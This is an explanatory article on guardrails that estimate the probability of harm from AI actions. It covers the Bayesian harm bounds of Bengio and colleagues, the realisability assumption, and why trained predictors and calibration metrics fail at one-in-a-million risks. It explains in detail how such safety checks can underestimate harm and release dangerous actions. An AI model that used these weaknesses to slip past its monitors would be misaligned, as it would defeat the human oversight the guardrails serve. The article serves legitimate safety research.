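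Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have published safety frameworks but not comparable limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of 12 developers and found none that stated an acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gives no acceptable probability for such harm. None of the 12 set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

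The review scored the frameworks against standards adapted from older industries, and the median score was 18%. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Most developers use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company might require stronger security once a model can carry out a cyberattack on a well-defended network by itself. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds cover whether harm is possible but often leave out what makes it likely, such as who the attackers are. Developers' frameworks also often lack the safety margins that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide that a model needs a guardrail, but cannot get a value for C from it.

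Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' thresholds into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm that would occur without AI. For cybercrime, they started from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs were their own assumptions, so they presented the results as an illustration. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

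Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds now, but use them mainly to help set capability thresholds. They argue that no company should base a strict decision rule on a risk threshold alone until risk estimates become more reliable. Their advice concerns a few major decisions, such as whether to release a model, which a board can discuss at length. A guardrail with a fixed C is a strict rule that applies to every action, usually with nobody to question the estimate.

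## What do the Bayesian harm bounds guarantee?

A guardrail that blocks actions automatically is dangerous if it can underestimate harm without anyone noticing. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues prove upper bounds on P\*, the true probability of harm. A guardrail could calculate these bounds without knowing which theory of the world is true. The oracle in the title is a system that can compute the exact posterior. The co-author who announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, called it "basically maths plus some toy experiments" and agreed that obtaining the oracle is the hard part.

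### A committee of theorists

The paper introduces its idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member gives a probability that it will cause harm.

Averaging the members' probabilities can produce an estimate far below the correct one. Suppose that 99 members put the probability of harm at one in a million, and the correct member puts it at 0.5. The average is about 0.005, which is a hundred times too low. Taking the highest probability instead guarantees a result at least as high as the correct member's, but then a single member that greatly overestimates harm can block every action.

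Some theories fit the data better than others, so a guardrail can ignore alarmist theories that the evidence has discredited. It must do this without discarding the correct theory, and the paper's proofs address when this is possible. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio lists confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things that would be unacceptable from a superintelligent AI. A guardrail that relies on the plausible theory that predicts the most harm is meant to avoid such errors.

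### Independent data

In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, like tosses of the same coin. If the true theory has nonzero prior weight and no two theories make identical predictions, the true theory's posterior weight approaches one as data accumulate. After some number N of observations, it always exceeds the weight of every other theory.

Proposition 3.3 uses this to bound the probability of harm. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the posterior weight by the harm probability that the theory gives for the proposed action. The theory with the largest product is the cautious theory, and the guardrail uses its unweighted harm probability as the estimate. After N observations, this estimate is never below P\*. If the cautious theory is the true one, the estimate equals P\*. Otherwise, the cautious theory's product is at least as large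 as the true theory's and its weight is no larger, so its harm probability is at least as large.

In the server example, after the agent found the recently opened file, theory A (temporary files only) had a weight of 0.961 and theory B (customer records) had 0.039. The products are about one in ten million for A and 0.02 for B. B is therefore the cautious theory, and the guardrail compares C with B's harm probability, 0.5, instead of the average, 0.019. Suppose A is true and each new clue is four times as likely under A as under B. The ninth clue brings B's product below A's, and the guardrail's estimate falls in one step from 0.5 to one in ten million.

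The proposition gives no value for N, so an operator cannot tell whether the guarantee has started to apply. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's weight and a rival's by the relative entropy, which measures how differently the two theories predict the data. This increase is tiny when the theories differ only about rare events. If accidents happen twice in a million trials and a rival theory puts the rate at once in a million, it takes about 12 million trials on average for the evidence to favour the true theory by 100 to 1.

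### Why the true theory keeps some of its weight

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because each action changes what the agent sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues let each theory assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations. The true theory may then never come to dominate, for example because a rival predicts the same observations and disagrees only about harm. But its weight is unlikely to fall very far, and the proof of this uses the reciprocal of that weight, W = 1 ÷ (posterior weight of the true theory). Bayes' rule updates it as follows:

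new W = old W × (probability of the observation, averaged over all theories by weight) ÷ (its probability under the true theory)

Suppose theory B is true in the server example. Its prior weight is 0.01, so W starts at 100. The agent then looks in the folder.

| What the agent finds | Probability if B is true | New weight of B | New W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recently opened file | 0.4 | 0.039 | 25.75 |
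| No such file | 0.6 | 0.0067 | 149.5 |

The average of the new W, using the probabilities under B, is 0.4 × 25.75 + 0.6 × 149.5 = 100, the same as the old W. When we take this average, the true probability of each observation cancels the divisor in the formula, leaving the old W times the sum of the averaged probabilities. That sum is one, or less than one if the rivals allow some observation that the true theory rules out. So W never rises on average, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.

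A supermartingale that is never negative has at most a 1/k probability of ever reaching k times its starting value, a result known as Ville's inequality. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price that never rises on average. If the price had a more than 1% chance of growing a hundredfold, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and waiting to sell until it did, which is impossible with such a price.

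Proposition 4.2 follows from setting k to 1/δ, where δ is a small failure probability that the designer chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. With δ = 0.01, if theory B is true and starts at a weight of 0.01, there is at most a 1% chance that its weight will ever fall below 0.0001, however long the agent runs. Histories misleading enough to push the weight below this limit have a total probability of at most δ under the true theory.

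Bengio and colleagues use two theories to show that no one can improve this limit without further assumptions. The first observation is a 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with certainty under its rival. All later observations are fair coin tosses under both. With probability δ, a 1 does come first and cuts the true theory's weight to roughly δ times its prior (if that prior was small), and no later observation can restore it.

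Statisticians have long used similar arguments to build confidence sequences, which are ranges that, with a chosen probability, contain the true value of a quantity at every moment. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) cites a version from 1970. Using such arguments in a guardrail against harm is newer.

### From weights to harm

Proposition 4.3, the weaker of two harm bounds, follows almost at once. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

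P\* ≤ (largest product of posterior weight and harm probability) ÷ (δ × prior weight of the true theory)

As long as the true theory's posterior weight stays above δ times its prior weight, its product divided by the denominator is at least P\*. Replacing that product with the largest one cannot lower the result. The denominator is usually very small, so the bound can easily exceed one, in which case it gives no information.

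The stronger bound uses the plausibility cut-off α. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose four theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.1. The guardrail keeps the second theory because 0.3 ÷ 0.9 is about 0.33. It drops the third because 0.09 ÷ 0.99 is just under 0.1, and it also drops the fourth. If α is 1, it keeps only the most probable theory.

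The combined weight never exceeds one, so every theory with a weight of at least α is in the set. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step (Proposition 4.4). Whenever the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least P\* (Proposition 4.5). This is the committee's rule with an added condition for when a member may be excluded.

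Both bounds keep the estimate from being too low but not from being too high, so a guardrail that assigned a harm probability of one to every action would satisfy them.

### What one in a million requires

The figures below follow from the formulas of Bengio and colleagues, who do not themselves apply their bounds to very small probabilities. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million, and the guardrail has to certify that an action's harm probability is at most one in a million.

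| | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier in the weaker bound | 10^8 | 10^12 |
| Largest weighted harm the weaker bound can accept | 10^−14 | 10^−18 |
| Stronger bound: α must be below | 10^−8 | 10^−12 |
| Most theories the set can hold, if the heaviest weighs 0.5 | 69 million | 690 billion |

The weaker bound is almost useless at this scale, even with more data. Even if the posterior puts all its weight on the true theory, the bound still multiplies that theory's harm probability by 100 million. With δ at 0.01, the guardrail could then approve only actions with a true risk below one in 100 trillion.

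The stronger bound has no multiplier, so the estimate can fall to P\* once the alarmist theories have dropped out of the set. The difficulty is now the search, because the guardrail may have to find the worst of tens of millions of theories for each action. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and they suggest finding cautious theories by sampling.

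The column with δ at 0.01 still leaves a 1% chance that the true theory drops out of the set at some point, after which the guardrail could underestimate a risk by any amount. Keeping the total probability of harm from an action to about one in a million therefore requires δ to be near one in a million as well, which lowers α to about 10^−12.

The probability δ covers the guardrail's whole lifetime, so it does not add up over actions as C does. Over n approved actions, the probability of at least one harm is at most δ + n × C. The operator of the chatbot service with 365,000 risky replies a year might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. They could allot 0.5% to δ and 0.5% to the replies, which would make C about 1.4 in 100 million for one year of use. With a prior weight of one in a million, α would have to be below five in a billion.

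### How much prior weight can the truth have?

A prior weight of one in a million is generous. The prior planned for Scientist AI halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of description, so a theory with that weight would have to fit into 20 bits, or less than three typed characters. A 100-bit theory has a prior weight of about 10^−30, so with δ at one in a million, α would have to be below 10^−36.

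A cut-off this small admits a great many theories that falsely predict catastrophe. For example, adding a clause such as "but the next deletion on this server will destroy everything" to the true theory gives a new theory that predicts all past observations equally well, so its weight is lower only because of the extra bits. If the true theory holds nearly all the posterior weight and takes L bits to describe, an α low enough for the guarantee keeps every such variant whose clause takes up to about L + log₂(1/δ) bits. For the 100-bit theory and a δ of one in a million, the limit is about 120 bits. The clause can nearly always be longer than the true theory itself, so a guardrail that meets the guarantee could block almost everything.

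*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the source of Proposition 4.4, offers a way to soften this. A system can first learn from a long run of observations and then use the resulting posterior as its prior. If, at each step, theories holding half of the weight confidently predict the wrong thing, the true theory's weight nearly doubles, and about 20 such steps would raise it from one in a million to a large share. With the true theory's weight at 0.5 and δ at one in a million, α could be just under 5 × 10^−7, which excludes doomsday clauses longer than about 21 bits.

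How well this works depends on how soon the theories make different predictions. Cohen and colleagues describe a bad case, in which many theories match the true one except that each makes a wrong prediction at a different step. The observations then rule out only one rival at a time, and the weight on the true theory barely rises. Theories about rare catastrophes are likely to behave similarly, since they make nearly the same predictions about ordinary days. The guarantee also doesn't cover the initial learning period, so someone has to keep the system safe by other means during that time.

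Choosing α requires an estimate of the prior weight of a theory that nobody has identified. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight, but say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating it. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) applies Ville's inequality to each parameter value's prior weight divided by its posterior weight. A guardrail could use the same ratio to avoid estimating the true theory's prior weight, by keeping every theory whose posterior weight is at least δ times its prior weight. The true theory would stay in that set with a probability of at least 1 − δ. But the rule doesn't account for how complicated a theory is. A theory with an added clause predicting catastrophe would pass as long as it fitted the data, however long the clause was, so the rule would suit a short list of sensible theories much better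 than a list of all possible ones.

A system with a very small α can still act without constantly asking for help. Cohen and colleagues tested an imitator, a program that learns to act like a human demonstrator, in a simulated travel agency. The program had to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients and considered about half a million models of how the demonstrator chose. It took each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigned to it, and asked the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10^−14, it asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. If the half-million models started with equal weights, this α corresponds to a δ of about five in a billion.

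That is encouraging, but the setting was favourable. The true model was on the list, and the models made clearly different predictions. Every question to the demonstrator also produced exactly the evidence the program needed, whereas a guardrail can't get evidence about a catastrophe by requesting a demonstration of one.

### Ten levers that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a gambling game with ten levers. Each lever has its own visible string of ten random binary digits, and the machine has a hidden one. A lever's average payout is the number of positions where both strings have a 1, and single payouts vary around this average with a standard deviation of one. The payout limit is the best lever's average payout. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends if there is an explosion.

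The agent chooses levers at random but favours those that it expects to pay well. Before each pull, a guardrail removes the levers whose estimated probability of an explosion is above C, and if none are left the episode ends. The experiment compared four guardrails, with results averaged over 10,000 episodes:

- one that uses the cautious theory from Proposition 3.3, although the data are not independent here
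- one that uses the worst theory in the plausible set, from Proposition 4.5
- one that averages over the posterior
- one that cheats by using the hidden string

The harm probabilities in this game are large. The best lever explodes on half of all pulls, because its payouts are as likely to be above its average as below it. For the other levers, the normal distribution gives these values:

| Average payout compared with the best lever | Probability of explosion per pull |
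|---|---|
| 1 lower | 0.16 |
| 2 lower | 0.023 |
| 3 lower | 0.0013 |

The cheating guardrail prevented every explosion when C was small enough, but at a C of 0.1 the machine exploded moderately often, as the accumulation formula predicts. That threshold allows a lever with a risk of 0.023, and pulling it 25 times carries a 44% chance of an explosion. Perfect knowledge of the risks does not prevent explosions if C is too high for the number of actions. The guardrail that averaged over the posterior also prevented all explosions at small values of C, so the ordinary Bayesian estimate was often good enough in this game.

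The bounds explain why the results for the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 depended so much on α. With α at one, only the most probable theory is left, which is often wrong early in the game, so the machine often explodes. With α near zero, earnings are low because meeting the guarantee makes the guardrail extremely cautious at the start. All 1,024 possible hidden strings begin with equal weight, so for a δ of 0.01 the proposition requires an α below about one in 100,000. At the first pull the plausible set then contains every string, including the one with ten 1s, under which each lever pays as much as it could. If the machine explodes at payouts above 5 and C is 0.1, the guardrail rejects any lever with more than three 1s in its own string, and the remaining levers can never pay more than 3 on average. Later payouts rule out some strings and may make more levers available.

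The experiment supports the logic of the bounds in a setting where all the assumptions of Proposition 4.5 hold. But even if there had been no explosions in the 10,000 episodes (250,000 pulls), the rule of three would only have put the average risk per pull below about 12 in a million.

### If no theory is exactly right

All of the bounds assume realisability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior weight above zero. That theory must give exactly the right probabilities for everything the system observes, not just for the hazard being assessed.

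Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the posterior never settles because the prior gives no weight to the true theory. A coin is fair, but the prior gives weight only to two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. (The paper uses a general bias; 60% makes the sums easy.) Each toss moves the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights up or down by the same amount, so it follows a random walk. After 100 tosses, an ordinary result such as ten more heads than tails gives odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of the 60% theory. After 10,000 tosses, an equally ordinary surplus of 100 heads gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1. The extra data have greatly increased the odds in favour of a false theory, and a later run of tails could favour the other one just as strongly.

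For independent data, the paper offers a partial replacement. If the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior weight gathers on the theories closest to it, as measured by relative entropy. In the coin example both theories are equally close, so together they hold all the weight even though neither comes to dominate. But a theory can be the closest overall and still be badly wrong about a rare harm. Suppose one theory is exactly right except that it puts a one-in-a-million hazard at one in a billion. Another gets the hazard right but gives a fair coin a 51% chance of heads. If each observation includes one toss and one chance for the hazard to strike, the error about the coin adds about 34 times as much relative entropy as the error about the hazard. The posterior weight will therefore gather on the theory that underestimates the hazard a thousandfold.

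Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption cannot hold in many practical settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. An unsigned forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects that checking the assumption would mean verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. This objection seems right for a general-purpose assistant, but in a narrow setting, such as a machine with a known set of possible faults, engineers may be able to list the theories and defend the list.

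Bengio and colleagues hope to weaken the assumption with partial theories, which explain only what matters for a decision, much as people imagine what might go wrong before doing something risky. A guardrail could then work without a single theory that is right about everything. They list this as an open problem and do not prove a bound that uses partial theories.

The proofs also need a countable set of theories, meaning that its members can be numbered one after another. Computer programs meet this condition, so it excludes little in principle, but it does rule out theories with a continuous parameter. If a failure rate can take any value between 0 and 1, and the prior spreads its weight evenly, each exact value has a weight of zero and no α is small enough. For such cases the paper cites existing theorems showing that the weight gathers in a shrinking region around the true value, but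 it does not turn them into harm bounds for a guardrail. Rounding to a million evenly spaced rates would give each a weight of one in a million, but then no theory could express a rate between zero and about one in a million.

Finally, every theory must assign a probability to harm, defined as a yes-or-no event. The paper leaves open how to produce data about harm and how to turn a safety rule in ordinary language into such an event. More computing power would not fill these gaps. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power can bring the predictor's output Q closer to the posterior P_n even with limited data, but cannot add a missing theory to the list.

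The 2026 safety case avoids the realisability assumption by making a weaker claim. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor by the probability of harm under P_n, whereas the 2024 bounds concern P\*. Their theorem can therefore hold even if no theory is exactly right, but it does not protect against a hazard to which the posterior assigns too little probability.

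## Why are learned models least reliable at tiny probabilities?

The bounds in the 2024 paper use exact Bayesian probabilities, but a working guardrail has only Q, the output of a trained network. Such a network can be quite accurate for ordinary probabilities. Near one in a million, it can be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still do well in training and on the usual tests. These errors have several causes, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

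### Too few examples

A network learns how common an event is from examples, and for a catastrophe there are few or none. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studies the effect of this scarcity on logistic regression, a simple model in which the log-odds of an event are a weighted sum of the inputs. When events are rare, the errors in the fitted weights shrink with the square root of the number of events, however many records there are. A hundred million records with 100 harmful outcomes therefore provide about as much information on harm as a far smaller dataset with the same 100. Wang also proves that a researcher can discard most of the harmless records without losing precision, provided that the remaining ones still greatly outnumber the events and the analysis corrects for the deletion.

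Fitting a model can fail when the data contain very few events. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) simulated a million records containing only two events. The researchers then drew 1,000 new datasets at random from these records and could not find a best fit for 110 of them. A dataset drawn this way has about a 13% chance of missing both events. The best-fitting probability is then zero, which probably explains most of the failures.

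Having too few events can also bias the estimates. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) describes how logistic regression on a small sample with few events can give probabilities that are too low on average. A common rule of thumb is to have 10 to 20 events per input variable, or up to 50 if the researcher also uses the data to choose the variables. The rule does not apply directly to neural networks, which have billions of adjustable weights but can also learn about one hazard from data on related ones.

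Testing a neural network's estimates for rare events requires knowing the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real text. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They treated its output as an artificial language in which they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence. New models trained on a million of these sentences mostly underestimated the probabilities of 500,000 others, and the error was worse for rarer sentences.

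Some underestimation is inevitable in such a test, because if we draw sentences from the true distribution, the average logarithm of the model's probability divided by the true one can never be positive. But the error also grew as sentences became rarer. With 30 million training sentences, it shrank at first and then levelled off without disappearing. The models had assigned the missing probability to nonsense. When the researchers scrambled sentences with up to 30 random changes, the models overestimated the probability of many of the results.

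These sentences were well inside the tail, with example probabilities ranging from about 3 in 100 million down to one in a billion billion. But a sentence's tiny probability is the product of many ordinary token probabilities, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a single yes-or-no estimate of harm.

### Tail errors cost almost nothing in training

Developers usually train predictors with log loss. If the predictor gives an event a probability of q, the penalty is −ln q when the event happens and −ln(1 − q) when it does not. The unit is the nat. If the true probability is p, the average penalty is

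−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q equals p. Subtracting that lowest value gives the extra cost of a wrong prediction, which is the relative entropy between the two probabilities:

extra cost = p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Suppose the true probability is one in 10,000 and the model predicts one in a million. Compared with predicting the true probability, the larger penalty when the event happens adds 0.0001 × ln 100, or about 0.00046 nats, to the expected log loss. The slightly smaller penalty when it doesn't happen subtracts about 0.0001. The hundredfold error therefore raises the expected log loss by about 0.00036 nats per query, about as much as predicting 51.3% for a fair coin.

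| True probability | Prediction | Extra cost per query, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00036 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000036 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.0095 |

The last row shows a hundredfold overestimate, which adds 26 times as much log loss as the hundredfold underestimate. Log loss therefore penalizes overestimating a danger more than underestimating it by the same factor, although underestimating is usually worse for a guardrail against catastrophe.

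The penalty for an underestimate also falls only on the rare queries where the event happens. Over 10,000 queries, the event happens once on average. The low prediction adds 4.6 nats of loss on that query and reduces the total loss on all the others by about 1 nat. In a batch of 1,000 queries, there is a 90% chance that the event never happens, in which case the underestimate scores better than the true probability.

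Under log loss, the penalty for any prediction above zero grows only with the logarithm of the error, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that the penalty becomes infinite if an event happens after a prediction of zero. Squared error, the main alternative, penalizes errors on tiny probabilities much less. A hundredfold mistake, such as predicting one in a million when the true probability is one in 10,000, adds only about one in 100 million to the average score.

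This calculation fits a theory of why language models are often well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. They argue that training usually corrects such errors, because a simple adjustment would lower the loss. That adjustment would lower it by about 0.023 nats per question, more than 60 times as much as correcting the hundredfold error in the tail. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect good calibration at tiny probabilities, unless the training data contain a very large number of such queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise attributes highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs to training on average loss.

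### Wrong labels set a floor

Suppose one action in a million causes harm, and 0.1% of the labels in the training data are wrong. Among a billion actions, about 1,000 are harmful, but about a million harmless ones are wrongly labeled harmful. If the inputs don't show which labels are wrong, a network that fits the data perfectly will estimate the probability of harm at about 0.001, which is 1,000 times the true rate.

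More generally, if the true probability is p and a share e of labels is wrong, the share of actions labelled harmful is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e ≈ p + e

If a model overestimates every probability by 0.001, it estimates the risk of a one-in-a-million action as 0.001001 and that of a one-in-10,000 action as 0.0011. The second action is 100 times as risky as the first, but its estimate is only about 10% higher.

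The effect on a guardrail depends on its rule. With a rejection threshold C of one in a million, it would block everything, while under the log-odds rule it can release answers it should block. If abstaining carries a risk of one in a million and answering carries one in 10,000, the true rise in log-odds is 4.6, but the estimated rise is only 0.09. That is below a threshold λ of 0.69, so the guardrail releases the answer.

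A developer who knew the label error rate exactly could subtract it. But to recover a signal of one in a million, they would need to know the rate to within about one in a million, which would require rechecking about a billion labels. Even if LawZero's predictor treated each label as a claim rather than a fact, it would still have to infer how often such claims are wrong.

Label errors distort tests as well as training. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the automatic scoring required an exact match, so it counted "Hazell" as wrong because the answer key had "James Hazell". Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by four percentage points for one model and three for another. It also made both look much better calibrated, because a confident correct answer looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong. If a few per cent of an answer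 key is wrong, a test cannot show whether a confidence of 99.9999% is justified.

### Smoothing, rebalancing and post-training

Some training methods deliberately keep outputs away from 0 and 1. In label smoothing, developers replace the targets 0 and 1 with values such as 0.005 and 0.995. The best-fitting output for an event that never happens is then 0.005, which is 5,000 times a threshold of one in a million. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, has a similar effect. In the simulations in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021), ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, strongly overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones.

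Developers also rebalance data by duplicating rare cases, inventing similar ones or dropping common ones. In the earlier example, a classifier's score of 0.99 meant a probability of one in 10,000 because the classifier was trained on balanced data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested three rebalancing methods on ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients, for outcomes such as death from sepsis. They made patients with and without the outcome equally common in the training data but kept the original proportions in the test data. None of the methods made the models better at ranking patients by risk, and all three made the probabilities less accurate, raising the average squared error by 0.029 to 0.080.

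According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), the damage grows steadily with the amount of oversampling. Researchers have often missed it because they did not measure calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for creating artificial examples of rare cases, found no calibration measure in any of the 71 experimental studies it examined.

Developers can avoid some of the error that comes from discarding harmless records. If a developer keeps every harmful record but only one harmless record in 10,000, Wang's correction for logistic regression is to subtract 9.2 from the predicted log-odds. For other kinds of model, Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration did not fully correct the probabilities. The rarest outcome in their own data, low blood sugar in intensive care, made up 1.85% of cases, so these results are weak evidence of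 how large the errors would be at one in a million.

Post-training turns a base language model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. If an answer is right 70% of the time, a base model should give it a probability of 0.7, but a model trained with reinforcement learning earns the most reward by giving that answer every time. Training therefore moves probability to that answer and shrinks that of the alternatives towards zero. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a similar explanation for overconfidence, called preference collapse.

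Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments, on models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They asked a model each question 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of replies that gave its most common answer. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of three models, the one trained on preferences between answers was clearly miscalibrated. The base model and the one trained only on example answers were better calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found average gaps above 0.3 between confidence and accuracy on competition mathematics, and reinforcement learning made the overconfidence worse.

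Developers can undo much of this harm, at least for ordinary probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.034 for models fine-tuned on correct examples of their own reasoning, compared with 0.135 after reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a calibration term to the reward, which improved calibration while accuracy stayed high. But the term uses squared error, so a hundredfold error in a tiny probability would barely change the reward. LawZero plans to train its predictor without rewards for outcomes, so this problem mainly affects guardrails that use an ordinary chatbot as the predictor.

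If such a guardrail asks the chatbot to write down a probability, rounding is also a problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that ordinary chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers to one set of questions, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that answers on a scale from 0 to 100 cluster on round numbers, even with GPT-5.2. The smallest nonzero whole number on that scale, 1%, is 10,000 times a threshold of one in a million.

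### Actions unlike any in the data

A guardrail is most useful for actions that nobody has tried before, and for these the predictor has to extrapolate. Suppose the log-odds of harm rise linearly with the number of servers a command affects, and the training data contain commands that affect one to ten servers. If the fitted line is correct in the middle of this range but its slope is too low by 0.1 per server, the estimated odds are off by a factor of at most 1.6 within the range. For a command that affects 60 servers, they are too low by a factor of more than 200. The true relationship may also be nonlinear, for example if the risk jumps once a command reaches the last backup.

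Wang's results assume that the inputs do not change an event's probability by orders of magnitude. Using a phone while driving, for example, makes an accident more likely, but accidents remain rare. A guardrail cannot rely on this assumption, because its purpose is to catch the few actions that raise the risk from almost zero to a substantial level.

*Beyond Confidence* (2023) also gives direct evidence that unusual inputs get worse estimates. It grouped inputs by a classifier's confidence and by how unusual they were. At the same level of confidence, the classifier was more overconfident about the unusual ones. For inputs from rare classes, it gave too much probability to the typical class. In harm prediction the typical class is "harmless", so if the same pattern holds, the estimated probability of harm will be too low for an unusual and dangerous action.

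### Why average calibration error misses the tail

Most calibration studies report expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort predictions into bins, usually 10 to 20 of equal width, and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often the event happened:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

The ECE formula uses absolute differences, which are always small when both the predicted and true probabilities are tiny. Suppose a predictor gives every action a harm probability of one in a million when the true risk is one in 10,000. Its ECE is about 0.0001. On one of Michael and colleagues' tests, the best of 11 language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an ECE of 0.025. The predictor would therefore appear 250 times better than Gemini, even though its estimates are too low by a factor of 100.

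The 2025 review of calibration metrics lists this among seven weaknesses of ECE, giving the example of a prediction of 0.001 for an event that happens 1% of the time. *TCE* (2023) adds that when an event is rare, a tester may be unable to tell whether a low score comes from good calibration or from the event's rarity.

The bins are also far too wide. With ten bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1, so it contains predictions of both one in a million and 9%. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) showed in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose the lowest bin holds a million actions. The predictor gives 1,000 of them a risk of one in a million when the true risk is one in 100, so they cause about ten harms. It overestimates the risk of each of the other 999,000 by one in 100,000. The predicted and observed totals agree and the ECE is zero, but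 a guardrail with C at one in 10,000 would release all 1,000 dangerous actions.

Nixon and colleagues also point out that networks usually make very confident predictions, so one or two bins often account for most of the score. One of several alternatives they propose uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, which gives more detail where predictions are common. Another leaves out all predictions below a cut-off such as 0.01, because the huge number of tiny predictions would otherwise dominate the score. That makes sense for an image classifier with a thousand categories, but it discards the entire range that a guardrail against catastrophe depends on. Nixon and colleagues accept that the rare event often matters most, and suggest giving extra weight to probabilities near 0 and 1 in such cases.

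### Do larger models and more reasoning help?

The best evidence that newer models are better calibrated comes from the preregistered study by Michael and colleagues. They asked models to guess a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the guess would be right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true probabilities from US life tables, so the results do not depend on a small sample of deaths.

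The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their stated probabilities also correlated more strongly with the true ones (0.94 against 0.48). These are large improvements, but the questions covered a limited range of probabilities. For guesses within one year, the hardest task, the true probability averaged 9.6% and the models stated 34.2%. For guesses within 20 years, it averaged 92.0% and they stated 80.5%. An average error of 0.037 is small in that range, but it is 37,000 times as large as a threshold of one in a million.

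It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from reasoning, because the study compared different models rather than the same models with and without it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were less well calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned first. The correct answer was usually the most common among 50 replies to a question, but by too small a margin, so the models were underconfident. The two results are compatible because the first study used the probability that a model wrote down, while Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement between replies. With 50 replies, the smallest share above zero is 2%, so agreement between replies cannot measure tiny probabilities either.

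In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, among base models that answered directly, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated, and even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated. LeBrun and colleagues, who did measure very small probabilities, found that a larger version of GPT-2 was only slightly better than a smaller one. Both versions are tiny by current standards, so a much larger model could do better.

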